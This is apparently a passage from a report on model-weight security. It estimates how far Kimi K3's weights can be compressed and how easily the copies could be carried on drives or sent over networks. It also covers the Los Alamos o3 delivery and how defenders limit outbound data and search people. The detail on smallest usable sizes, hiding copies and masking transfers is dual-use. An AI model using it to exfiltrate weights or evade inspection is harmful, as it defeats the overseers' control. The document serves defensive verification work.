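GrEarl's version of K3 uses a different number of bits per weight for different parts of the model. The experts use a format that stores 256 weights in 84 bytes, or 2.625 bits each. Attention and other layers that every token passes through get 4.5 bits and make up only 3.3% of the file. The output layer, which turns the model's final internal numbers into a score for each possible next token, gets 8.5 bits because no later layer can average out its errors. Raising it from 4.5 bits added 0.06% to the file size. The whole model averages 2.67 bits per weight.

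A group called QuantTrio also varied the bits among the experts. Its Hugging Face page lists 3 bits for the experts in layers 1 to 32, 2 bits in layers 33 to 91 and 4 bits in layer 92, the last. That averages 2.37 bits, but the page gives 2.50. An extra 64 bits for each group of weights, usually 512 of them, would account for the difference. QuantTrio's format needs such extra data because it fits a new set of allowed values to each group. The attention weights and shared experts stay at 16 bits and take up 115 GB of the 965 GB file. The file as a whole therefore takes 2.8 bits per parameter, although this version's name includes "2.5Bit".

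### Kimi K3 in smaller sizes

The table converts all sizes to decimal units and divides by 2.78 trillion parameters. "Top-1" is the measure that Unsloth calls top-1 accuracy.

| Version of K3 | Size | Bits per parameter | Share of native size | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, native | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 100% | Reference |
| Unsloth "Q4" | 1.51 TB | 4.3 | 97% | Perplexity unchanged |
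| QuantTrio, 2.5-bit experts | 965 GB (899 GiB) | 2.8 | 62% | Weight error only |
| GrEarl | 929 GB (865 GiB) | 2.7 | 59% | Weight error only |
| Unsloth "2-bit" | 861 GB | 2.5 | 55% | Top-1 90.4% |
| Unsloth "2-bit", smallest | 711 GB | 2.0 | 46% | Top-1 84.1% |
| Unsloth "1-bit", larger | 649 GB | 1.9 | 42% | Top-1 81.2% |
| Unsloth "1-bit", smallest | 594 GB | 1.7 | 38% | Top-1 78.9% |
| vcruz305 | 330 GB | 0.95 | 21% | Top-1 73.7%, four short tests |

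Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions in a text at which the compressed model and the original choose the same most likely next token. A score of 78.9% means that the two models agreed at 78.9% of positions, not that the compressed model answered 78.9% of questions correctly. Both models make each prediction from the same preceding text, so a disagreement at one position does not affect the next.

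A token that differs from the original model's isn't always a mistake. If the original gives "quick" a probability of 41% and "fast" 40%, a tiny error can reverse their order without harming the sentence. Unsloth recommends running K3 with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and with that setting even the original would often produce different tokens from one run to the next.

Perplexity gives a better sense of how much the predictions have changed. It is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. By this measure, the 861 GB version is noticeably worse than the native model, and the 594 GB version is much worse. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 1.46 for the native model, 1.74 for the 861 GB version and 2.58 for the 594 GB version. These correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of 69%, 58% and 39% for the right token.

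How well a quantized model works depends on how skilfully its weights were rounded, as well as on its size. Unsloth tested someone else's 619 GB version, slightly larger than its own smallest, and found a perplexity of 54.6, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 2%. Unsloth has an interest in making rival versions look bad, but it would be hard to produce a gap that wide just by choosing a favourable text. GrEarl also cut the typical weight error of one version from 33% to 28% by searching for better scales, without increasing its size. An inspector who finds a 600 GB file therefore can't tell from its size whether it holds a working model.

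### What the smallest versions still do

QuantTrio and GrEarl measured how far the rounded weights are from Moonshot's. GrEarl's typical error is 28% of the typical weight. QuantTrio reports 45% for its 2-bit layers and 18% for its 3-bit layers. If both uploaders define the error in the same way, QuantTrio's 2-bit layers are about as distorted as those in GrEarl's much smaller 567 GB version of K3, which has an error of 46%. Neither uploader has measured how these errors affect test scores. GrEarl, who does not own enough hardware to run the model, says the errors do not show how much the output suffers. One user who ran GrEarl's 929 GB version reported coherent answers, well-formed tool calls and retrieval of a fact from a 26,000-token text. These results show that the model works, but they do not measure how much quality it has lost.

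The 330 GB version comes with the most impressive scores and the least explanation. vcruz305, in *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, another Hugging Face page, compares it with the full model:

| Test | Full K3 | 330 GB version |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95% | 95% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 96% | 92.5% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 85% | 79.5% |

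The uploader has promised to publish the method but so far says only that all 82,432 routed experts are present. The reported 330 GB is hard to explain, because the format named in the files, IQ1_S, normally takes about 1.56 bits per weight, which would put K3's routed experts alone at about 530 GB. The uploader may have changed the format or made each expert smaller. Outsiders can download the files to check the 330 GB figure, but until someone does, it is one person's claim.

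The scores are also weaker evidence than they look. HumanEval has 164 problems, most of which need only a few lines of code, and both versions score close to the maximum. GSM8K is similarly easy for a model of this class. On MMLU, the share of wrong answers rose from 15% to 20.5%, an increase of more than a third. The AIME result supports the uploader most, because AIME problems take a long chain of reasoning and the score fell by only 3.5 points.

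A short test can miss the damage from rounding because it gives the model few chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, and rounding lowers this to 99.5%. A one-step test would need thousands of questions to detect the difference. On a 200-step task in which any mistake causes failure, the chance of success falls from 82% to 37%. Real tasks are more forgiving, since a model that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error and fix it. But rounding can also make the model worse at recovering, for instance by making it repeat itself. Multiple-choice tests also understate the damage, because some wrong answers become right by chance and offset part of the loss.

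For this reason, Unsloth came to distrust its headline number. It now also has the original and compressed models each write 32 tokens in response to each of 300 prompts, many from programming and agent tests, and compares the results. For Qwen3.8-27B, agreement on this test was around 25% for a 2-bit version and no more than 8 to 10% for smaller versions. One version with 8% agreement still had a top-1 score of 77%. Unsloth warned that 1-bit versions loop, return empty answers, and fail to call tools or call them endlessly. It advised using them only for short factual questions, since general knowledge survives heavy rounding.

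The warning may not apply to K3. Qwen3.8-27B has a hundredth of K3's parameters, and larger models usually lose less performance from rounding. Unsloth also reported in November 2026 that a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made with its newest method scored 65.8% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks done on a computer's command line. Moonshot reports 67.5% on DeepSWE for the full K3. A model with broken tool use could not score nearly as high as the 1-bit version did, so 1-bit versions can handle long tasks if the model and the method suit each other. The scores do not measure how much performance was lost to rounding, which would require testing the original model under the same conditions.

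Independent tests are scarce, and their results don't all agree. In 2026, the blogger edmcman ran versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as coding agents on 500 tasks. The 16-bit version solved 36.2% and a 5-bit version solved 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 16-bit version ran out of time on 275 tasks, many more than the compressed versions, so speed may explain part of its score. A run with different serving software, vLLM, solved 46.0%, which suggests that the choice of software mattered more than moderate rounding. In earlier tests of a 2-billion-parameter model, edmcman found that KL divergence, a standard measure of how much a compressed model's predictions differ from the original's, did not reliably predict success on the tasks.

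For K3, the most thorough comparison is of a version that saves no space. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) converts the experts to NVFP4 and most of the attention weights to 8 bits, for a download of about 1.6 TB. It scored within a point of the original on all six tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 (80.2% against 80.3%) and a test of reasoning over long documents. The smaller versions need tests like these, but the evidence for them is mostly demonstrations. In the discussion on Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, people compare simulations of a bursting aquarium that different versions programmed from a single prompt, and one user asks for proper benchmarks across all the sizes.

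The 861 GB version probably keeps most of K3's ability, because it agrees with the original at nine positions in ten, and in Unsloth's tests on a smaller model the sharp drop came just below that level. At 594 GB the model can still write working programs, but nobody has shown that it can do the long tasks that make a frontier model worth hiding. A state with a secret copy could run its own tests and keep the smallest version that passed.

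## How far compression can go

Unlike quantization, which saves space by changing the weights, lossless compression stores the same numbers in fewer bits, much as a ZIP file shrinks a document. A program can later restore the original file bit for bit, so the restored model gives the same outputs and has the same cryptographic hash. Lossless compression saves about a third of a 16-bit file but much less of a 4-bit one, so it does little for a model like Kimi K3.

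### Short codes for common values

ZIP programs save much of their space by finding repeated sequences, and weights contain almost none. *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) tested two fast compressors that rely only on repetition, and neither saved any space. After a model's parameters were shuffled into random order, the exponents (the bits that give each weight's magnitude) still compressed almost as well as before, because the savings come from some values being more common than others.

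Suppose a field can take four values, and half of all weights have the value A, a quarter B, an eighth C and an eighth D. A fixed-length code needs two bits for each. A variable-length code gives the common values shorter codes:

| Value | Share of weights | Fixed code | Variable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

The variable code averages ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. It needs no separators, because no code is the beginning of another: 0100110 can only mean A, B, A, C. Entropy is the lowest average that any such code can reach, and its formula is

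H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each value. Here it also comes to 1.75 bits. If all four values were equally common, the entropy would be 2 bits and there would be nothing to save. Huffman coding, the method that most of these studies use, builds the best possible set of codes from the shares.

In BF16, the exponent takes up eight of the 16 bits. The weights 0.090 and 0.077, for example, are 1.44 × 2⁻⁴ and 1.23 × 2⁻⁴, so they share an exponent. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but trained models use only about 40 of them, and some far more often than others. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined, the three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights and the top seven more than 95%. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui et al., 2025) puts the entropy of the exponent at about 2.6 bits.

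The other eight bits look random. Positive and negative weights are about equally common, and the digits are spread almost evenly between one power of two and the next. *LCT* (2026) calculates that, for weights that follow a bell curve and are rounded to BF16, coding all 16 bits instead of just the exponent saves only another 0.08 bits per weight. The limit is therefore about 8 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight, or two thirds of the original size.

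Real compressors get close to this. ZipNN, a program by Hershcovitch and colleagues, shrinks BF16 models by about a third. DFloat11, a format by Zhang and colleagues, saved 28 to 32% on 15 models and shrank Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 812 GB to 551 GB. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the restored weights matched the originals exactly.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reports a smaller saving for its system, Unweight, which shrinks a distribution file of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 22% (Galicer, Nikulin and Branch, *Unweight*). Cloudflare compresses only the multilayer perceptrons, which hold about two thirds of that model's parameters, because it wants to keep the weights compressed while the model runs. Decompressing them on the fly currently reduces the model's speed by 30 to 40%. Someone who only wants to store or send a model can compress all of it and decompress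 it once before use. ZipNN compressed up to 13 GB per second on a large server. At that rate, compressing a 5.56 TB BF16 copy of K3 would take about seven minutes.

### What is left at 8 and 4 bits

Rounding weights to 8 bits removes much of the redundancy that lossless compression exploits. The usual FP8 format has only four exponent bits, which leaves less to compress. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*, shrank five FP8 language models by 10 to 15%. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, shrank another by 17%.

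At 4 bits, how much further the weights can be compressed depends on how the quantizer chose the codes. The block scales in MXFP4 and NVFP4 spread the weights fairly evenly over the 16 codes. Heilper and Singer found these codes almost random and left them uncompressed, but they compressed the block scales. The scales made up a tenth of an NVFP4 copy of DeepSeek-R1, and compressing them reduced the file size by 5%.

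If the weights in each block of K3 follow a bell curve, the MXFP4 codes have an entropy of about 3.8 bits, so perfect coding would shrink them by about 5%, or 70 GB. If K3's scales compress as well as DeepSeek-R1's, compressing them would save about 40 GB, and compressing the layers that Moonshot left in BF16 would save another 40 GB. Together, these savings would shrink the download from 1.56 TB to about 1.4 TB.

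Hershcovitch and colleagues saved 9 to 15% on some models quantized with GPTQ or AWQ, another common method, but nothing on files in GGUF, the format of most of the small K3 versions. Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026), in *LazyWeights*, made quantized weights easier to compress by spacing the allowed values more widely, so that more weights shared the common codes. They used GPTQ to offset the extra rounding error. After Huffman coding, their files were 6 to 31% smaller than the best standard GGUF versions that met the same limit on lost quality. They tested only three models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. If the method also works on large models, the small versions of K3 could shrink somewhat further without losing more quality.

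Tan, Chen and colleagues calculate in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) that some 4-bit files could shrink much further, by a factor of six to ten. These files use plain 4-bit formats that don't scale weights in groups, so most weights have been rounded to the same few values. They compress well because the rounding has thrown away most of the information. For formats that do scale weights in groups, the same analysis finds that files are only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as their entropy requires.

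| Format | Model | Lossless saving | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | Hershcovitch and colleagues |
| BF16 | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | Zhang and colleagues |
| BF16, perceptrons only | Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | Galicer and colleagues |
| FP8 | Llama 3 70B | 17% | Heilper and Singer |
| FP8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | Yang and colleagues |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Several | 9–15% | Hershcovitch and colleagues |
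| NVFP4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | Heilper and Singer |
| GGUF | Several | None | Hershcovitch and colleagues |

Lossless compression can shrink a set of related models, such as a laboratory's archive of checkpoints, much more than it can shrink a single model. A program can store one model in full and only the differences for the rest, and many of those differences are zero. Heilper and Singer compressed the difference between successive BF16 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model to as little as 38% of its original size.

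### Removing experts

Pruning deletes parameters instead of storing them in fewer bits. In a mixture-of-experts model, the obvious candidates are the experts that the router seldom selects. Removing an expert also requires removing its entries from the router, which then selects among the remaining experts.

Hugging Face's *qtum/Kimi-K3-GGUF* page offers a version of K3 with 64 of the 896 routed experts (7.1%) removed from each layer. The uploader wanted K3 to fit in a computer with 512 GiB (550 GB) of memory. Rounding the experts to about 1.6 bits per weight and most of the other weights to about 4 bits had reduced the model to 580 GB, and removing those 64 experts per layer reduced it to 540 GB.

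To choose which experts to remove, the uploader ran about 120,000 tokens of sample text through K3 and recorded how often the router picked each expert and how strong the signals inside it were. Usage was very uneven. In layer 40, the most used expert handled 57,948 tokens and the least used handled 52. The uploader then removed the 64 experts with the weakest total signal in each layer. Together they carried 0.6% of the signal in the median layer and 2% in the worst. Removing 96 experts per layer would have doubled the median loss to 1.2%, because each additional expert removed carries more signal than the last.

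The uploader tested the loss by measuring perplexity on 12 short passages of Wikipedia text, about 6,000 tokens in all:

| Version | Size | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native precision | 1.56 TB | 1.35 | 74% |
| Rounded, all experts | 580 GB | 1.92 | 52% |
| Rounded, 832 experts | 540 GB | 1.96 | 51% |

Rounding did far more damage than pruning on this test. The uploader concludes that pruning had "no measurable quality cost", because the increase of 0.04 is smaller than its standard error of 0.07. But a test this small could have missed an increase of up to 0.18, about a third of the damage from rounding. Both versions were tested on the same passages, so comparing them passage by passage would probably have been more precise.

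The choice of text is a bigger problem. The sample used to decide which experts to remove was 35% code, 30% English and 25% Chinese, and the English came from the same Wikipedia collection as the test. An expert that matters mainly for Arabic or organic chemistry could appear unused in that sample, and removing it would hardly affect the test result. The uploader also tried some Chinese reasoning and programming prompts and found that the answers were still good, but those prompts would not reveal such a loss either.

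The same uploader tried to avoid pruning by storing the experts at 1.125 bits per weight, which keeps only the sign of each weight and one scale for every 128 weights. The file shrank to 501 GB, but the model's perplexity rose to about 500,000. That is worse than random guessing, which has a perplexity equal to the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, rarely more than about 260,000. Such formats suit models trained with one-bit weights from the start rather than models rounded afterwards.

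### How much a parameter can store

Another way to look for a lower limit is to measure how much information a model holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did this in *Physics of Language Models*, using invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, nearly all chosen at random from fixed lists. A city from a list of 200 takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits to specify, and a whole biography, including the name, takes about 50. Twenty million biographies therefore contain about a billion bits of information.

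Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on these biographies and used the models' predictions to calculate how many bits each must have stored. After seeing every fact 1,000 times, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times fewer bits per parameter, even though it used less than a tenth of its parameters for any one token.

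In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which a model can only memorize because they contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so writing it down without the model took 704 bits, or 11 per token. The researchers measured how many of those bits the trained model saved. As they added more strings, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for memorization.

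For a model with 3 trillion parameters, 2 bits per parameter come to 0.75 TB and 3.6 bits to 1.35 TB. A compressed model can be smaller than this and still work, as Unsloth's smallest version of K3 does at 1.7 bits per parameter. But if a model really holds 2 bits of facts per parameter, compressing it to 1.7 bits must lose some of them.

A frontier model may hold much less than that. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter when they saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. When seven eighths of the training text consisted of other random biographies, the amount of useful facts they stored fell by a further factor of 20. Ordinary training data also contains many facts that appear only a few times among a lot of other text. The measured capacity also depends on the test set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a test modelled on Morris and colleagues'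 that used random labels instead of strings and gave about 0.8 bits per parameter.

The owner of a hidden copy may not need all the facts either, since a model with access to documents can look up a birth date lost in compression. The model's value probably lies more in skills such as programming and planning, and neither experiment measured how many bits those take.

Rounding can destroy information well before a file reaches these limits. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized their trained models to 8 bits per parameter without losing any facts, but at 4 bits the models kept only 0.7 bits of facts per parameter. Four bits are enough to hold two bits of facts, so the loss came from the rounding method. They suggested training with the rounding in place, as Moonshot later did for K3.

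### The practical limit

The amount of training may also affect how far a model can be compressed. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) studied several hundred small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. It found that the more text a model of a given size was trained on, the more performance it lost when its weights were rounded after training. Past a certain point, further training made the rounded model worse. This suggested that heavily trained frontier models would be hard to compress.

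Later work on larger models points to a different cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracked open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. It found that rounding errors grew mainly when developers reduced the size of the training steps towards the end of a run, largely regardless of how much data the model had been trained on. A developer's choice of training settings can therefore make a model easier or harder to compress, and an inspector cannot predict the smallest usable size from the amount of training data.

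Brown and colleagues reported in January 2026 that small models could be compressed much further when the recipient could retrain them, but they based their claim about larger models on error in the weights, not on task performance. Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs can also preserve many of the larger model's abilities, but this produces a different model rather than a compressed copy.

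The smallest versions of K3 with a clearly documented method and published evidence that they work are between 540 and 600 GB. The unexplained 330 GB version would be well below that range, but the failed 501 GB version shows that using fewer bits is not enough on its own to produce a smaller working version. An inspector looking for a model of K3's size should plan for about 0.6 TB and treat anything much smaller as possible but unproven.

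The table scales these results to 3 trillion parameters. "Demonstrated" means tests on large models found little or no loss. "Partly tested" means the method works but has not been tested on long tasks or on a model this large. "Extrapolated" means the size is based on a claim that nobody has independently confirmed.

| Form of a 3-trillion-parameter model | Bits per parameter | Size | Status | Basis |
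|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 6.0 TB | Demonstrated | Usual training format |
| BF16, lossless compression | 10.9 | 4.1 TB | Demonstrated | Llama 3.1 405B, restored exactly |
| 8-bit | 8.4 | 3.2 TB | Demonstrated | Amazon's Ergo in MXFP8 |
| 4-bit, trained with rounding | 4.5 | 1.7 TB | Demonstrated | Kimi K3 as released |
| 4-bit, lossless compression | 4.1–4.3 | 1.5–1.6 TB | Partly tested | 5% saved on DeepSeek-R1, estimate for K3 |
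| "2-bit" | 2.5 | 0.93 TB | Partly tested | K3 version that agrees with the original on 90% of tokens |
| "1-bit" | 1.7 | 0.64 TB | Partly tested | K3 version that agrees on 79% of tokens |
| "1-bit", 7% of experts removed | 1.6 | 0.58 TB | Partly tested | K3 version tested on 12 short passages |
| Below 1 bit | 0.95 | 0.36 TB | Extrapolated | One uploader's unexplained version of K3 |

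## Carrying the weights on a drive and sending them over a network

A complete copy of Kimi K3 fits on a memory card about the size of a fingernail, and a fast connection can send it in minutes. Three versions of K3 cover most of the file sizes that matter to an inspector: the 5.6 TB copy in BF16, the 1.56 TB download and a heavily compressed copy of about 600 GB.

### What fits on a drive

In mid-2026 the largest microSD cards held 2 TB. Sandisk lists one of its 2 TB cards at 15 by 11 by 1 mm and 0.26 grams. Another, the Extreme Pro, sold for $569.99, according to Tom's Hardware's *8TB SD cards are set to ship shortly after a two-year delay*, and Sandisk was preparing a 4 TB card. Horne (2026), in *Need more phone or handheld storage?*, reported a 1.5 TB card on offer for $299.99 in October. That card is 60 GB too small for K3 as released, but could hold the model if lossless compression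 reduced it to 1.4 TB.

Portable solid-state drives (SSDs) use the same kind of memory in a bigger case and write much faster. Sandisk's 8 TB model weighs about 50 grams and would fit in a shirt pocket, judging by the dimensions in BuyDig's *Sandisk 8 TB Extreme Portable SSD External Solid State Drive Black*. It cost $889 in June 2026, according to Best Buy's *SANDISK* listing. ProGrade Digital (2025) launched a 16 TB drive at $2,999.99, and Adorama's *Prograde Digital PG10 16TB USB 4.0 External SSD, Black* lists its dimensions.

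Data centres use larger drives. Mikeshouts' *Glyph Blackbox Plus U.2 Enterprise NVMe SSD* describes a 30.72 TB drive sold in a portable case. TechRadar's *The largest SSD and hard drive in 2024* lists a 64 TB drive at $10,900, and manufacturers have since released drives of more than 120 TB. Many large organisations also keep backups on magnetic tape. A cartridge in the LTO-10 format, which went on sale in 2025, holds at least 30 TB and is about 10 cm square and 2 cm thick.

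| Device | Capacity | Dimensions (mm) | Mass | Price | Write speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandisk microSD card | 2 TB | 15 × 11 × 1 | 0.26 g | $570 | 30–150 MB/s |
| Sandisk portable SSD | 8 TB | 102 × 53 × 10 | 50 g | $889 | 1,000 MB/s |
| ProGrade portable SSD | 16 TB | 145 × 65 × 21 | – | $3,000 | 1,560 MB/s |
| Glyph data-centre SSD in a case | 30.72 TB | – | – | – | 1,050 MB/s |
| LTO-10 tape cartridge | 30 TB | 105 × 102 × 22 | about 200 g | – | 400 MB/s |

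Prices for the same capacity vary widely. *VectoTech Rapid 16TB USB SSD* (Jacobi, 2026) gives a price of $1,699 for a slower 16 TB portable drive. *16TB M.2 SSD hits retail if you’re ready to drop $16,000* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an internal 16 TB drive quadrupled in price in four months to $15,935. Even the higher price is about a five-thousandth of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

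The copying time is the file size divided by the write speed. Copying K3's download to the 8 TB drive takes 1.56 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 1,560 seconds, or 26 minutes.

| Device | 600 GB | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card at 150 MB/s | 1 card, 1.1 hours | 1 card, 2.9 hours | 3 cards, 10 hours |
| microSD card at 30 MB/s | 1 card, 5.6 hours | 1 card, 14 hours | 3 cards, 52 hours |
| 8 TB portable SSD | 1 drive, 10 minutes | 1 drive, 26 minutes | 1 drive, 1.6 hours |
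| 16 TB portable SSD | 1 drive, 6 minutes | 1 drive, 17 minutes | 1 drive, 1 hour |
| 30.72 TB data-centre SSD | 1 drive, 10 minutes | 1 drive, 25 minutes | 1 drive, 1.5 hours |
| Tape cartridge | 1 tape, 25 minutes | 1 tape, 1.1 hours | 1 tape, 3.9 hours |

Real drives often write more slowly than their makers advertise. The microSD card reaches 150 MB/s at best, and its speed rating guarantees only 30 MB/s for sustained recording. ProGrade Digital advertises a sustained 2,000 MB/s for its 16 TB drive, but a test in PetaPixel's *ProGrade’s PG10 Portable SSD Now Has a Whopping 16TB Capacity* (2025) measured 1,559 MB/s after heavy use. One buyer who reviewed Samsung's *8TB Portable SSD T5 EVO USB 3.2 Gen 1 (Black)* reported that the drive slowed to between 2 and 50 MB/s once it held more than about 6 TB, and that the last 300 GB took roughly a day. Sandisk (2026) announced a faster 8 TB portable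 drive for the second half of the year, with speeds of up to 4,000 MB/s, at which copying K3 would take six and a half minutes.

So neither the drive's mass nor its price is much of an obstacle. Even ten resumable checkpoints of a model like K3, totaling 330 TB, would fit on 42 of the 8 TB drives, which together weigh about two kilograms. A defender can instead control access to the files, which the person copying them needs for anywhere from a few minutes to a couple of days.

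### The delivery to Los Alamos

In at least one documented case, a developer delivered the weights of a closed frontier model by hand. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide a model to the US national laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model of the same series on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

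In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the reasoning model o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, to be installed on the Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, described the delivery that April in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Venado had no connection to the wider internet, so scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, used the model over the laboratories' own systems.

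At first the scientists used o3 for many kinds of research. Vox reports that Venado moved to a secure network in August so that they could also use it for work on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado, but said only that the move to the classified network happened "earlier this year". The announcement from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, refers only to "o-series" models (NNSA, 2025). Neither announcement mentions a delivery, so Vox is the only source for the briefcases and the guards.

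The case shows that a leading developer and a government found it practical to move a frontier model by hand. Vox does not report the size of the files, the number of briefcases or drives, whether OpenAI had encrypted the data, or what happened to the drives afterwards. We can infer little about the model's size from the use of briefcases, because a 15-litre briefcase half full of 8 TB drives could hold more than a thousand terabytes.

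It was also an authorised transfer between willing parties, so neither had reason to hide it from the other. Someone moving a secret copy would use drives that looked the same, but would not bring armed guards.

The destination is the harder problem for an inspector. If a later agreement required OpenAI to delete o3, inspectors would also have to account for a copy on a classified network that holds data on American nuclear weapons. Few governments would let foreigners examine such a network. Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data on magnetic tape instead of an accessible network because the data is so sensitive. A tape library like that could hold thousands of copies of a frontier model, and inspectors would have little chance of getting permission to read the tapes.

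### How long a network transfer takes

Network speeds are in bits per second and file sizes are in bytes, so the formula includes a factor of eight:

seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second.

K3's download is 12.48 × 10^12 bits. At 1 Gbit/s (10^9 bits per second), it takes 12,480 seconds, or about three and a half hours. The table also includes a 33 TB resumable checkpoint of a model of K3's size.

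| File | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 GB | 13 hours | 80 minutes | 8 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5.6 TB | 5 days | 12 hours | 75 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 33 TB | 31 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 44 minutes |

Many homes have a connection of 100 Mbit/s or more, and 100 Gbit/s is an ordinary speed for a single link in a large data centre. Actual transfers are slower than the link speed because other traffic shares the line and some data has to be resent. Carrying a drive is often about as fast as using a network, since a courier who takes a day to deliver a full 16 TB drive moves data at an average of 1.5 Gbit/s.

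Whether a transfer of this size stands out depends on what the data centre does. At roughly four bytes of text per token, a user who receives 400 tokens per second, the speed Amazon offers for Ergo, gets 1.6 kilobytes per second. One such stream would take 31 years to match the size of K3, but a million would take 16 minutes. In a data centre that serves millions of people at once, a copy of K3 could be a small part of a day's outgoing traffic, especially if the service also produces images and video. A site that only trains models has much less reason to send out terabytes.

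Ordinary traffic also includes weights. A developer that releases a new model has to send it to every data centre that will serve it, and may keep backups elsewhere. An inspector who sees several terabytes leave a building cannot tell from the volume alone whether the transfer was ordinary, and has to find out where the data went and whether the developer declared it.

People routinely move large open-weight models outside data centres. Unsloth, QuantTrio and others had to obtain all 1.56 TB of K3 to make their smaller versions, which they then uploaded. The five Unsloth versions in the earlier comparison total 4.3 TB. A thousand complete downloads of K3, all legal, would total 1,560 TB. Someone monitoring a country's internet connections would see many transfers as large as a frontier model. If the senders used encryption, as most websites now do, they could not tell which transfers contained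 a closed model.

### Limiting what leaves the building

The size of the weights helps a defender most if the defender limits how much data can leave the data centre. With a limit of 10 GB a day, sending the BF16 copy of K3 would take 560 days, even if the sender used the entire allowance every day and nobody noticed.

By then, open-weight models may be more capable than the copied model, unless an agreement has stopped new releases. The delay also gives the defender many chances to notice that a connection is always full.

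Compression shortens the delay in proportion. At 10 GB a day, the 1.56 TB version takes 156 days to send and a 600 GB version takes 60. To make the 600 GB version take 560 days, the defender would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 GB a day. A defender should therefore base the limit on the smallest version that would still be worth having, rather than on the files the developer uses. The size of that version is uncertain, as the unexplained 330 GB copy of K3 illustrates, and better compression methods could make an adequate limit inadequate even if nothing changes at the defender's site. A fine-tuned add-on of 170 MB could be sent in under half an hour at 10 GB a day.

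A site with less legitimate output can set a tighter limit. Ten gigabytes a day is about 2.5 billion tokens of text. That would be enough for a laboratory of a thousand researchers, who would each get 2.5 million tokens a day, but too little for a public service with a hundred million daily users, who would each get 25. Volume limits therefore suit models that a developer keeps for internal use much better than models it sells. For a popular service, the defender would also have to check that the outgoing data is the text that users requested.

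A limit also protects only the copies behind it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that developers keep weights mainly in data centres but that some were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected developers to end this practice. That may not be very disruptive, since RAND's Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory would not need direct read access to the full weights of a frontier model. No practical limit on volume would prevent the theft of algorithmic secrets, which Thiergart said are much harder to protect than weights because a few lines of code can hold one.

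All of this assumes that the operator wants to keep the weights from leaving. When a government might be making an extra copy, inspectors need to measure the outgoing data with equipment that the government can't alter, and they need to know about every cable. They also have to watch the doors, because a network limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive in their pocket.

### Searching people and buildings

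A guard with an X-ray scanner can find a portable SSD in a bag but cannot tell what is on it. High-security sites therefore ban devices outright, so that carrying one is a violation whatever it contains. AI Frontiers describes American facilities for classified work with entire zones where staff may not bring phones, USB drives, cameras or even fitness trackers. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency also began requiring two authorised people to sign off on decisions about sensitive data, which makes it harder for one person to copy files unobserved.

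A microSD card is much harder to find than an SSD. Searching everyone closely enough to have a good chance of finding a card would be slow and intrusive, and few staff or host governments would accept it every day. Scanning would not destroy the data, since Sandisk describes its cards as X-ray proof and magnet proof.

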